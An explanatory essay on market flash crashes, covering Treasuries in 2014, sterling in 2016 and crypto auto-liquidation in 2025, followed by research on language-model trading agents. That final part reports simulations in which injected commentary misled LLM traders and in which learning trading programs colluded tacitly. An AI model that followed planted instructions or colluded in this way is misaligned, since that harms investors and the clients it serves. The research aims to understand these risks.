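On 15 October 2014, the price of US government debt rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar in under a minute, then soon regained most of it. Investigators had traced the accidents at Knight and Citigroup to specific mistakes, but when they studied detailed trading records of these two events, they found neither a faulty program nor a mistyped order. This raises the possibility that a market can be disrupted without any fault.

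### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The American government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. The gap between the day's highest and lowest yield on the ten-year Treasury averages about 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On 15 October 2014 it was 37 basis points. Only three days since 1998 have had a larger gap, and all three had major policy announcements.

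Staff from five American agencies reconstructed the day in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). At 8:30 a.m. the government published retail sales figures slightly weaker than economists expected. Past releases suggest this should have lowered the yield by about 2 basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes. Many investors who had bet on rising interest rates were closing those bets, which may explain part of the overreaction. Those trades don't explain why the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% between 9:33 and 9:39, with no news, and was back at 1.99% by 9:45.

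More than half of the trading in ten-year Treasuries and their futures normally comes from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by program. Many of them would count as high-frequency traders. Their share rose sharply during the swing, and so did the share of trades in which a firm was both buyer and seller:

| Share of trading in the ten-year Treasury | Ordinary days | Price rising, 9:33–9:39 | Price falling, 9:39–9:45 |
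|---|---|---|---|
| Principal trading firms, bonds | 56.3% | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Principal trading firms, futures | 51.1% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Firms trading with themselves, bonds | 5.6% | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Firms trading with themselves, futures | 2.7% | 11.5% | 4.8% |

Trading volume was six to ten times its usual level, but the orders waiting in the book for the ten-year bond were only about 20% of their average for that time of day. The principal trading firms had made their orders much smaller while keeping their bids and asks close together. Banks that deal in Treasuries had widened the gap between theirs, and for short periods they offered almost no bonds for sale. Even so, trading never stopped, and the price moved in small steps.

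### The search for a cause

The staff found nothing comparable to the 75,000-contract sale of 2010. Near the start of the swing, someone bought futures on $300 million of bonds in one order, and an order for $210 million followed 22 seconds later. Orders of that size are common, and neither moved the price much directly, but they used up offers that other traders did not fully replace. No group of traders changed its overall position much during the 12 minutes, so a big investor in a hurry is an unlikely explanation.

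Some of the programs run by principal trading firms kept posting bids and asks, which is probably why the price didn't jump. Others bought as the price rose. These purchases mostly added to existing positions, so they weren't just offsetting the risk from market making.

During the 2014 swing in Treasuries, some firms traded with themselves. A firm may run one program that posts offers and another that buys when it detects a certain pattern, and the second may buy from the first. This can happen without a malfunction if neither program tracks who owns the order on the other side. The firm's holdings don't change, but the trade looks like real demand in the data other firms' programs receive. While the price was rising, such trades made up almost a fifth of the excess of buying over selling in the ten-year bond. Trading platforms offered a setting that blocks them, but it was optional for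 many firms. The U.S. Department of the Treasury left open whether the self-trading contributed to the swing, and made no finding on whether any of it was illegal.

The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39 the price of the 30-year future had risen far enough to bring some large, older sell orders into view, and it began to fall at about the same time. Most of those orders never traded, so if they stopped the rise, it was because traders or their programs changed their trading when the orders appeared.

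Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, looked for a cause in the stock market, which had opened three minutes before the swing. They counted "mini flash crashes", in which a single stock moves by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. There were 13 in those three minutes, compared with an average of 2.5 and a maximum of five in the same minutes of the previous ten trading days. They argue that investors' programs detected the instability and moved money into Treasuries for safety, but accept that they can't show direct cause and effect. Markets had been nervous since 8:30, and that could have caused both the mini crashes and the swing.

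The agencies found no single cause in the records they had, but those records left out trades between dealers and their customers, as well as options and interest rate swaps. A large order or faulty program in one of those markets could have gone undetected.

### How caution can empty a market

The simplest way for a market maker to limit its losses is to post smaller orders when prices become more volatile. A model with invented numbers shows what happens when every firm does this.

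Suppose ten firms are each willing to risk $20,000 a minute. When the price moves by 0.1% a minute, each can offer $20 million of bonds, because 0.1% of $20 million is $20,000. Then a burst of buying moves the price by 0.2% in a minute, and each firm halves its offer to $10 million to stay within its limit. If the same amount of buying arrives in the next minute, only half as many bonds are on offer, so the price moves about twice as far.

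| Minute | Price move | Each firm's offer afterwards | All offers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | $20 million | $200 million |
| 1 | 0.2% | $10 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 0.4% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $2.5 million | $25 million |

The amount of buying is the same in minutes 1, 2 and 3. If all ten firms had kept their original offers, the price would have kept moving by 0.2% a minute and each firm would have risked $40,000, twice its limit. But a firm that did this alone would have risked over $100,000 by the third minute. Each firm is therefore right to withdraw if it expects the others to, even though they would all face a calmer market if they all stayed.

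Real markets are more complicated than the model, because high prices attract sellers and firms use different rules. Still, as in the model, the principal trading firms responded to volatility mainly by posting smaller orders, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury treats as rational risk management. People also pull back when markets are volatile. In *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), Chris Salmon of the Bank of England summarised the inquiry into the fall in sterling and said that both human and automated traders had withdrawn.

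### Sterling after midnight

The pound's fall began just after midnight in London, early in the Asian trading day, when few sterling specialists were at work. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), a paper by Bank of England staff, follows the fall second by second using data from one Reuters trading platform. In the minute before the fall, traders had about £60 million of orders waiting near the current price. Between 00:07:03 and 00:07:11 they traded £252 million, nearly all of it started by sellers, and the pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*. The gap between bids and asks hardly changed until 00:07:14, but three seconds later almost no bids were left.

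Noss and his colleagues estimated from the pound's past responses to orders that selling on this scale should have lowered its price by between 1% and 2.9%, depending on the assumptions. The pound fell by 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which is within that range, but the whole fall was nearly 10%. So the initial drop looks like an ordinary response to heavy selling, and most of the fall had another cause.

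The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the main inquiry, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017). The report attributes the event to a combination of factors, especially the time of day and mechanical selling, including sales by banks that had sold options.

Suppose a bank has sold a customer the right to sell it £100 million at $1.20 per pound. While the pound trades at $1.26, the customer will probably never use this right, and the bank might protect itself by selling £20 million. If the pound drops to $1.20, the customer is about as likely to use the right as not, and under its formula, the bank should have sold about £50 million in total. It therefore has to sell another £30 million, which can push the pound down further. Portfolio insurers sold shares in 1987 by much the same logic. According to the inquiry's summary, which the blog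 Trading Game reproduces, such hedging "appears to have played an important role", and stop orders "may also have had an impact".

The pause in futures trading may have made the fall worse, although it was a safety measure. The exchange in Chicago automatically halted trading in sterling futures, but currencies trade on many platforms, and the others stayed open. Some market makers used the futures price to set their own bids and asks. According to the BIS, losing this guide encouraged them to withdraw, as did the lack of bids on the main trading platform. Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* that the unexplained part of the fall "might support" the idea that the pause made things worse. But market makers could have left for other reasons, and the price would then have fallen in the same way.

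The inquiry also points to the staff on duty in Asia, who had less experience of trading sterling, lower risk limits, and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. This explanation is plausible, since someone has to decide whether a program should keep running in a market it wasn't designed for. But it is an inference about a group of people, and nobody has measured how much difference better-informed staff would have made.

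The evidence that dealers withdrew is much firmer. Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018), in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, studied confidential reports of trades in currency derivatives, mostly agreements to exchange pounds and dollars at a set price on a later date. During the crash, dealers' trading volume was less than 1% of normal, and the cost of buying and then reselling was about 60 times higher. Dealers usually pass on the risk of their customers' trades by trading with each other. Trades between dealers normally make up 61% of the market, but their share fell to 2%, and dealers could offset only 31% of their customer trades.

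Schroeder and colleagues also found that dealers were better informed than their customers during the crash, which is evidence against the idea that dealers left because their customers knew more. They left because they had nobody to pass the risk on to. Hedge funds and other financial firms bought some of the pounds on offer, but at lower prices and, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, in amounts too small to stop the fall.

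### Who lost money

The Treasury yield ended the day only 6 basis points below the previous close. A ten-year bond loses roughly 0.09% of its value for each basis point its yield rises, so someone who bought $100 million of bonds at the highest price and sold them five minutes later would have lost about $1.2 million. Whoever took the other side of those trades would have gained as much. Treasury yields influence the rates on mortgages and many other loans, so a lasting jump could have affected millions of borrowers, but a 12-minute swing was too short to do so.

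Sterling's fall did more visible damage. The BBC's *Sports Direct hit by slide in pound* reported that the retailer expected the fall to reduce its profit by about £15 million because of the contracts it used to protect itself against currency movements. Its shares closed 9% lower. Other losses depended on what counted as the lowest price. Some trades took place at $1.13 or below, but Risk.net's *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion* reported that a group of banks wanted to set the official low at $1.18. With that low, an investor's instruction to sell at $1.15 would not have been triggered, and the investor would have kept the pounds instead of selling them at a loss.

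No bank or other institution important to the whole financial system suffered a serious loss, and other currencies were little affected. On the five-level scale, both events were brief disruptions of a market. The BIS suggested traders may have learned from earlier episodes, which would count against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that disruptions accumulate. But it also found that such events were occurring in a broader range of markets, and warned that they could undermine confidence.

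### Testing one program at a time

Knight could have found its fault by giving Power Peg a single test order. A test like that wouldn't reveal the danger in the invented market above, because each of the ten programs does exactly what its owner wants. Replaying the prices of a real crash wouldn't help much either. The program being tested would cut its orders and stay within its limit, but the recorded prices wouldn't respond to its orders. The problem would show up only if someone ran many firms' programs together, and firms keep their programs secret from one another.

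According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, one risk of automated trading is that a firm can carry out its strategy perfectly and still harm liquidity by changing course abruptly, especially if other firms react the same way. Searle could still trace the disruption to people, because people wrote all the rules, but there may be no single rule that anyone should have written differently.

Neither case proves that every program worked as intended. The investigators saw orders and trades, which don't always show what a program's owner meant it to do. The BIS found "little, if any, hard data" for a mistyped order or market abuse in 2016, but didn't rule them out. Regulators had also been looking at the activity of a Citigroup trader in Japan, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Irish Times' *What caused October’s sterling flash crash?* Citigroup said its trading operations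 had functioned appropriately in a thin market, which may well be true, but the pound fell by the same amount either way.

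## Automatic liquidation in crypto markets in October 2025

Software on cryptocurrency exchanges closes many traders' positions as soon as their losses reach a set limit, whereas firms in the Treasury and sterling swings could decide when to withdraw. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* points out that exchanges can close a position before its owner has time to react. On 10 and 11 October 2025, exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of positions, the largest total on record.

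### How one forced sale leads to the next

The most popular crypto derivative is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a coin such as bitcoin and never expires. Traders who gain when the price rises are "long", and those who gain when it falls are "short". One side regularly pays the other a fee, which keeps the contract's price close to the coin's. In 2024, trading in perpetuals on centralised exchanges came to about $58.5 trillion, more than three times the trading in the coins themselves, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026).

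Perpetuals let people make large bets with little money. Suppose a trader deposits 10 as margin and takes a long position of 100. If the price falls to *P*, the trader has lost 100 − *P*, which leaves 10 − (100 − *P*), or *P* − 90. If the exchange requires margin of at least 5% of the position's current value, it will close the position when

*P* − 90 = 0.05 × *P*

This happens at a price of about 94.7. The price has dropped by only 5.3%, but the trader has lost more than half of the margin. Closing the position is called forced liquidation. To close a long position the exchange has to sell, and the sale pushes the price down towards other traders' limits. Someone who bought at 98 with the same leverage reaches the limit at 92.8. Traders who bought at 100 with different amounts of margin have limits spread over a wide range:

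| Margin behind a position of 100 | Price at which the exchange sells |
|---|---|
| 50 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 84.2 |
| 10 | 94.7 |
| 6 | 98.9 |

Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu (2026) reviewed the terms of eight large platforms for the BIS in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* and found that some allow positions of up to 150 times the margin, even for small investors. At that level, a 0.7% fall in price uses up the whole margin. The platforms usually don't promise to warn customers before liquidating their positions.

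### When the margin runs out

Sometimes the price falls too fast for the exchange to sell in time. If it can sell only at 85, the trader has lost 15 but put up 10, and traders on the short side are owed 15. Some exchanges keep an insurance fund to cover the difference.

If the fund runs out, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which means closing profitable positions to cover other traders' losses. In the example, it would close a short position at 90 instead of 85. The short trader would receive 10, which is all the losing trader had.

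In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) traces auto-deleveraging to the exchange Huobi in 2015. Most exchanges choose whose position to close by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by their leverage, a formula that the exchange BitMEX adopted in 2016. A trader with a 20% profit and leverage of 10 scores 200, and one with a 50% profit and leverage of 2 scores 100. The exchange closes the first trader's whole position, if necessary, before closing any of the second's. In *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) argue that an exchange would reduce its own risk more by trimming the most leveraged accounts a little at a time.

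Traditional exchanges leave more of this to people. When the price of nickel soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled completed trades, which led to lawsuits. Auto-deleveraging is faster and follows a rule that traders can read beforehand, but it can harm careful traders. A firm might own bitcoin on one exchange and hold a short position on another to protect itself against a fall in price. If the second exchange closes the short position, the firm is exposed to any further fall and may have to sell its bitcoin.

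Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trading records, adds a step before auto-deleveraging. According to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, a shared fund takes over a position once its margin falls below two-thirds of the required level. In the example, that would happen at about 93.1. The transfer doesn't push the price down because it involves no sale on the open market.

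### The crash

Share prices fell sharply on Friday 10 October because of the trade dispute between the United States and China. At 4:50 p.m. in Washington (20:50 UTC), when traditional markets had closed but crypto exchanges were still open, President Trump announced further measures against China, including a 100% tariff on Chinese imports (White, *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*).

Most of the fall took about half an hour. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that bitcoin dropped more than 14% from the day's high, to about $104,800, and ether, the second-largest coin, dropped 12%. Many smaller coins fell much further. ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest exchange. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* reports that Binance blamed some of these lows partly on buy orders that customers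 had placed years earlier and never cancelled. These orders had much the same effect as the stub quotes of 2010.

According to Binance, market makers' automatic risk controls cut their positions as prices fell, and bids almost disappeared on several large exchanges. Binance also said that high fees on the Ethereum network slowed transfers between exchanges, which made arbitrage harder. The cryptonewz article *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026) summarises Binance's account.

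On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging ran more than 40 times in ten minutes. Chitra counts 34,983 closures affecting 19,337 accounts, and estimates that the exchange took at least $45 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. But Campbell and colleagues cite another analysis that found the exchange closed short positions near the bottom of the market. The owners of those positions had therefore already made most of the available profit, and they avoided losing some of it in the rebound.

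The figure of $19 billion is very uncertain. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues call it a lower bound, because many exchanges report only one or two liquidations per second, however many occur. Hyperliquid, which reports every liquidation, accounted for half of the total although it had only 5% of the open contracts. The data firm CoinGlass thought the total might be $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Yellow's *Crypto liquidations surpass $150 billion in 2025, CoinGlass reports*, but Amberdata counted only $9.89 billion in *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds*.

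These figures measure the size of the positions closed, not the amount people lost, although news reports often present them as losses. When an exchange closes a $100 position backed by $10 of margin, the trader loses at most $10. The losses were still widespread, since exchanges liquidated at least 1.6 million accounts, according to SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*.

### Mispriced collateral on Binance

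Binance let customers use some tokens as margin, including USDe, which is designed to be worth a dollar, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of the coins ether and SOL. Binance valued these tokens at the prices on its own exchange, where there were now few buyers. USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance but stayed at $0.99 on other exchanges, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* reports that WBETH fell to about $431, roughly an eighth of ether's lowest price that day.

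A trader could therefore lose a position that was otherwise safe. If the margin of 10 in the earlier example had been in USDe, it would have been worth 6.5 on Binance at the low, and the exchange would have sold the position at 98.4 rather than 94.7. With WBETH as margin, it would have sold even if the price of bitcoin had not moved.

Days before the crash, Binance had announced that it would start valuing WBETH and BNSOL by the coins they represent, but it had not yet made the change. Binance's system for moving assets between accounts also slowed down from 21:18 to 21:51 UTC, and some customers saw balances of zero. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues report that an outage kept some investors from closing their positions.

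### The dispute over the cause

Nearly four months later, the largest exchanges were still blaming each other in public, according to CoinGecko. Star Xu, the head of the exchange OKX, blamed a Binance promotion that paid 12% a year on USDe. He said it encouraged customers to build up loops of borrowing, which turned a shock into a breakdown. Binance denied this. Others suspected a deliberate attack. An attacker would have had an obvious opportunity because Binance's announcement had drawn attention to how it priced the tokens before the exchange fixed the problem.

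The mispricing probably came too late to have started the crash. Binance says that the serious errors began at 21:36, after about three-quarters of the day's liquidations. Binance has an interest in saying so, but Amberdata's figures support its account, with 70% of the liquidations Amberdata counted taking place in the 40 minutes from 20:50. The mispriced tokens were therefore mainly an aggravating factor, though an attacker could still have sold heavily earlier in the evening. The mispricing reportedly cost customers about $600 million.

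Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* gives a simpler explanation, that bad news hit a highly leveraged market with few orders in the book. Open bitcoin futures and options had exceeded $100 billion before the crash. This explanation fits the timing best, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the news and how much from forced sales setting off more forced sales.

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tried to measure this on Hyperliquid. The method combines two quantities: how far the price falls for each dollar of forced sales, and how many dollars of further forced sales a fall of that size triggers. In the first half-hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of 0.33% triggered about $20 million more. The ratio is therefore about 0.2. If each round of sales is a fifth the size of the one before,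 an initial $100 million leads to a total of

100 / (1 − 0.2) = $125 million

A ratio of 0.9 would have produced $1 billion, and at 1 the selling would have continued until there was nothing left to sell. On this evidence, Hyperliquid's forced sales made the crash worse but did not set off an uncontrolled chain of further sales. The price fell below many traders' limits almost at once, and 88% of the forced selling after 20:50 was over by 21:20.

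Hyperliquid's shared fund probably helped keep the ratio low. In the worst minute, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions, and the fund absorbed $576 million. Overall, the fund took on 63% of the forced selling.

The study can't show what happened across the whole market. A forced sale on Binance could lower the price on Hyperliquid and trigger sales there, but the calculation would treat that fall as external. Garcia Seuma leaves this question open, and it would be hard for anyone outside the exchanges to answer. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations.

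Market makers also drew criticism. As in the Treasury market in 2014, each firm could reasonably protect itself. In March 2026 Binance tightened its rules for market makers, including a ban on sharing revenue with the projects whose tokens they trade, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Tightens Market Making Rules In Wake of Crash Criticism* (2026).

### What the software needed to know

An exchange's program liquidates a position based on the position's size, the current price and the value of the margin. It needs no concept of a tariff, and no information about whether the price fell because of news, an attack or a mistake.

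An accident in July 2026 shows this more clearly than the October crash because it involved no bad news. Hyperliquid had a perpetual future that tracked the shares of SK Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker. A technical fault made the contract's price feed drop from $1,131.40 to $872.25 in two minutes. Hyperliquid liquidated $59 million of positions within minutes, according to Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes*. The software was following the same kind of rule as in October.

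USDe had not really lost a third of its value, since it was trading near a dollar on other exchanges. A program with a good model of crypto markets might have recognised this, but a simple comparison of prices on several exchanges would also have caught the error. After the crash, Binance changed how it calculated the tokens' prices.

Even a perfect understanding of the news would not have helped the liquidation systems much with the bitcoin positions. A trader whose margin is nearly gone may soon owe more than they have, whatever caused the price to fall. An exchange that waited for the price to recover would be risking money it owed to other customers.

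### Who bore the losses

Most of the October 2025 liquidations stood, whereas American exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the 2010 crash. Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had used the three mispriced tokens as collateral between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC. They received the difference between the price at which Binance had liquidated them and the market price at midnight UTC, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena's USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. By January 2026, Binance's payments to users had passed $328 million. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) puts the total compensation Binance offered to customers and businesses at around $600 million.

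Traders whom Binance liquidated at 21:10 only because bitcoin had fallen did not qualify for the automatic payment, since the exchange had made no pricing error to correct. Binance denied liability for traders' losses, and it did not take money back from traders who had profited from the mispricing.

Bitcoin was back at $115,000 by 15 October, according to AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025), so people who owned it outright had recovered much of their loss. The rebound didn't help traders who had bet on bitcoin with borrowed money, because forced liquidation had already closed their positions and made their losses permanent.

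On the five-level scale, this was a severe disruption of a market. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues saw no major collapses afterwards, unlike in 2022, when the failure of the crypto lender Celsius contributed to a chain of bankruptcies. Banks were largely unaffected, mainly because they had little direct exposure to cryptoassets.

The way exchanges handle losses probably helped too. In 1987, firms had to borrow from banks to meet their margin payments, so market losses quickly became a problem for lenders. Crypto traders had put up their margin in advance, and the exchanges sold before most of them could run up large debts. Insurance funds and profitable traders covered much of what remained. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, the forced sale of its positions led to losses of about $20 billion, half of which fell on a handful of banks that had dealt with it. In crypto, the automatic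 sales hurt traders but also kept their losses from becoming bad loans. In Perrow's terms, the exchanges were tightly coupled to one another but only loosely coupled to the banks.

The danger to the exchanges themselves is hard to judge because many large ones don't publish financial statements. Institutional investors were reportedly among the biggest losers, and little is known about their links to banks. Those links matter more as banks hold more cryptoassets for themselves and their clients, because a crash of the same size could cause losses well outside the crypto market.

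## Language-model trading agents and whether more capability reduces the risk

The liquidation software of October 2025 couldn't distinguish a false price from a real one. If crashes happen because programs lack that kind of understanding, traders that understand more should make markets safer, as Gary Smith's argument implies. Stuart Russell's argument suggests that such traders would make markets less safe if they had the wrong objective. Language-model trading agents are a better test of these arguments than the older programs were. In these agents, a language model reads prices and news and decides what to buy or sell, and ordinary software sends the orders. Nearly all the evidence about how these agents behave together comes from simulated markets.

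### Whether capable models trade alike

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better individual traders could make a market worse. It splits each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, buying it is corrective because it pushes the price towards $120. The non-corrective part is everything the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. It may be sensible, but it doesn't systematically move the price towards the true value.

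The researchers gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios, which differed in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran every scenario five times on each model and averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trades that mispricing explained, and measured how closely the rest matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. This held whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with a ranking based on people's votes, neither of which involves trading. Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies, so if a bank buys a second model from another supplier, its output may not be independent of the first model's.

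The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of the pairs. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, not the strongest available. The more capable models may also have matched each other because they all read the analysts' views sensibly, while the weaker ones reacted erratically. But evidence from outside finance is similar. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers, and another that found more such agreement among more capable models.

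### Why adding agents doesn't cancel the error

Independent errors tend to cancel out, because some agents buy too much while others buy too little. Correlated errors don't. Suppose there are *N* agents, the non-corrective part of each one's trade has variance *s*², and the correlation between any two agents is *r*. The variance of their average is then

Var = (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *r* *s*²

Squaring the sum of all the agents' errors gives *N* terms for single agents, which average *s*² each, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms for pairs, which average *r* *s*² each. Dividing by *N*² turns the sum into an average and gives *s*²/*N* + (*N* − 1)*r* *s*²/*N*, which rearranges into the formula. The first part of the formula shrinks as agents join the market, but the second part doesn't depend on *N*.

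Suppose each agent typically buys or sells 10 shares too many, so that *s*² is 100:

| Number of agents | Variance of the average if *r* = 0 | Variance of the average if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 50.0 |

With a million independent agents, the average error is about a hundredth of a share. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average error is about 7 shares, which adds up to 7 million shares on the same side of the market. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and calculated that averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

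Greater capability could still lower this floor. If better models raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut *s*² from 100 to 40, the floor would drop from 30 to 24. Ross and colleagues accept that the floor rises only if the growth in correlation outweighs the fall in variance. They show that correlation grew with capability, but they give one floor for the whole group of models, so it is unclear whether the more capable ones had a higher floor. Their "capability paradox" is plausible but only partly demonstrated.

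### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and dropped to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Each copy received the current and recent prices, its own cash and share holdings, and a rough estimate of the true value. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

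When the information was sound, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models made up more of the traders. This was true for all three models tested, but the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped least when language models made up the whole market. The remaining error was then about 2.1 for Sonnet, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Sonnet traded the most cautiously and so corrected mispricing more slowly.

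In another set of markets, every agent read eight comments each round. When the comments were a vague mixture of good and bad news, the language models still priced the asset better than random traders did. In the hostile version, all eight comments said that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. An agent that followed this advice would value a share estimated at $120 at less than $100, so it would sell at $100 instead of buying.

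When only language models were trading, the hostile commentary made pricing errors five to seven times as large as in a market of purely random traders. Every order had pushed the price the right way with the mixed commentary, but with the hostile commentary only 68% of orders did so for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The most capable model was therefore wrong most often. Because these models can use news, they can also be misled by it, unlike the selling program of 2010, which couldn't read.

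The size of these errors shouldn't be taken literally. Each condition had only five runs in the first set of markets and three in the second. The commentary contained false news and also told the agents what to believe, so the experiment partly tests whether language models follow instructions. Real news is also rarely unanimous for long. When the agents made up the whole market, there were no sceptical investors to profit by buying the underpriced asset.

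The experiments also leave a gap in the argument about capability, because they didn't test what happens in a market where different models resemble each other. The 64 scenarios compared different models, but each simulated market contained copies of only one. Much of the similarity between agents in the markets came from their identical starting portfolios rather than from shared reasoning, since agents with the same holdings ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

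### Shared views and shared rules

Agents that manage people's savings might also act alike. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the independent researcher Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' portfolios. The simulation used the real stock returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and added the effect of the agents' trades. Each agent forms a view of every stock, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades.

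Kohli took the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, and the share of clients using each provider from data on chatbots, where one provider had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026. With these figures, the agents' views vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. The variance of 50 in the table above is also what two independent agents would have. Even if clients were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

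In Kohli's simulations, concentrating clients with fewer providers didn't increase market-wide selling. An agent that prefers one stock to another buys the first and sells the second, so the agents' shared preferences cause crowding in particular stocks but mostly cancel out across the index.

Automatic risk rules caused the market-wide selling. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile. If a client's limit was 12% volatility and the portfolio's volatility rose to 24%, the agent would sell half the shares. Some agents also halved their holdings after a loss of more than 15%. These rules closely resemble the portfolio insurance of 1987, and applying them doesn't require a language model.

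In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents pushed the index down by at least 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market, and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The agents' effect on the index was roughly one and a half to two times as large because they checked risk every day and traded immediately.

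Kohli also replayed past crises and found that agents managing a tenth of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. They would not have deepened the long decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back as volatility subsided before the bottom.

Dividing clients equally among ten providers had practically no effect on market-wide selling. Giving clients different risk thresholds cut selling by about half. Combining different thresholds with spreading sales over five days and capping the agents' share of trading in a crisis cut selling by 63%. None of these changes requires an agent to understand more about the market.

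The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Ross and colleagues' market had only one asset, so any shared opinion was about the whole market. In Kohli's market, most shared opinions were about which stocks to prefer. But when Kohli made every agent too pessimistic for five days, the index fell by about 1.2%. It fell by 1.05% when the error affected only a provider with 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equal providers. Using several providers therefore protects well against one of them failing, but poorly against news or risk rules that they all share.

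Kohli models the agents as formulas rather than language models, and represents other investors only as a limited capacity to absorb trades. Real investors might buy from the agents when prices fall, or sell ahead of them, as some did in 1987. The 5% share is also an assumption, since agents don't yet manage money on that scale.

### Programs that learn to collude

A market can also work badly without crashing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators with private information about an asset's value. If the speculators all trade heavily on that information, they quickly push the price to the right level and make little profit. They would earn more by acting as a cartel and trading less heavily.

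The speculators were programs using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each program kept a table of estimated profits, one for each combination of situation and action. After each trade, it adjusted the relevant estimate towards the actual result. It usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random. Each program's situation consisted only of the asset's value and price in the previous period, and the programs couldn't communicate. They still earned more than competitive traders would have under a wide range of conditions.

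When there was little random trading in the market, the programs learned a form of punishment. If heavy trading moved the price beyond a certain level, all the programs traded aggressively and their profits dropped, so each one learned to limit its trading.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose cautious trading always earns 5, while bold trading earns either 16 or −4 with equal chance, an average of 6. A program that loses 4 may lower its estimate of bold trading below 5 and stop trading boldly, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. A program that earns 16 continues to trade boldly until a run of losses lowers its estimate below 5 too. Over time, the programs abandon bold trading, although any one of them would earn more on average by returning to it. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in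 Financial Markets*, calls the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. That is a fair objection to the word "collusion", and it matters in law because regulators normally look for evidence of communication or intent. But as with Searle's argument about motives, the objection doesn't reduce the harm, since other investors trade at worse prices whatever the behavior is called. Goldstein concludes that regulators may need a different test for algorithms.

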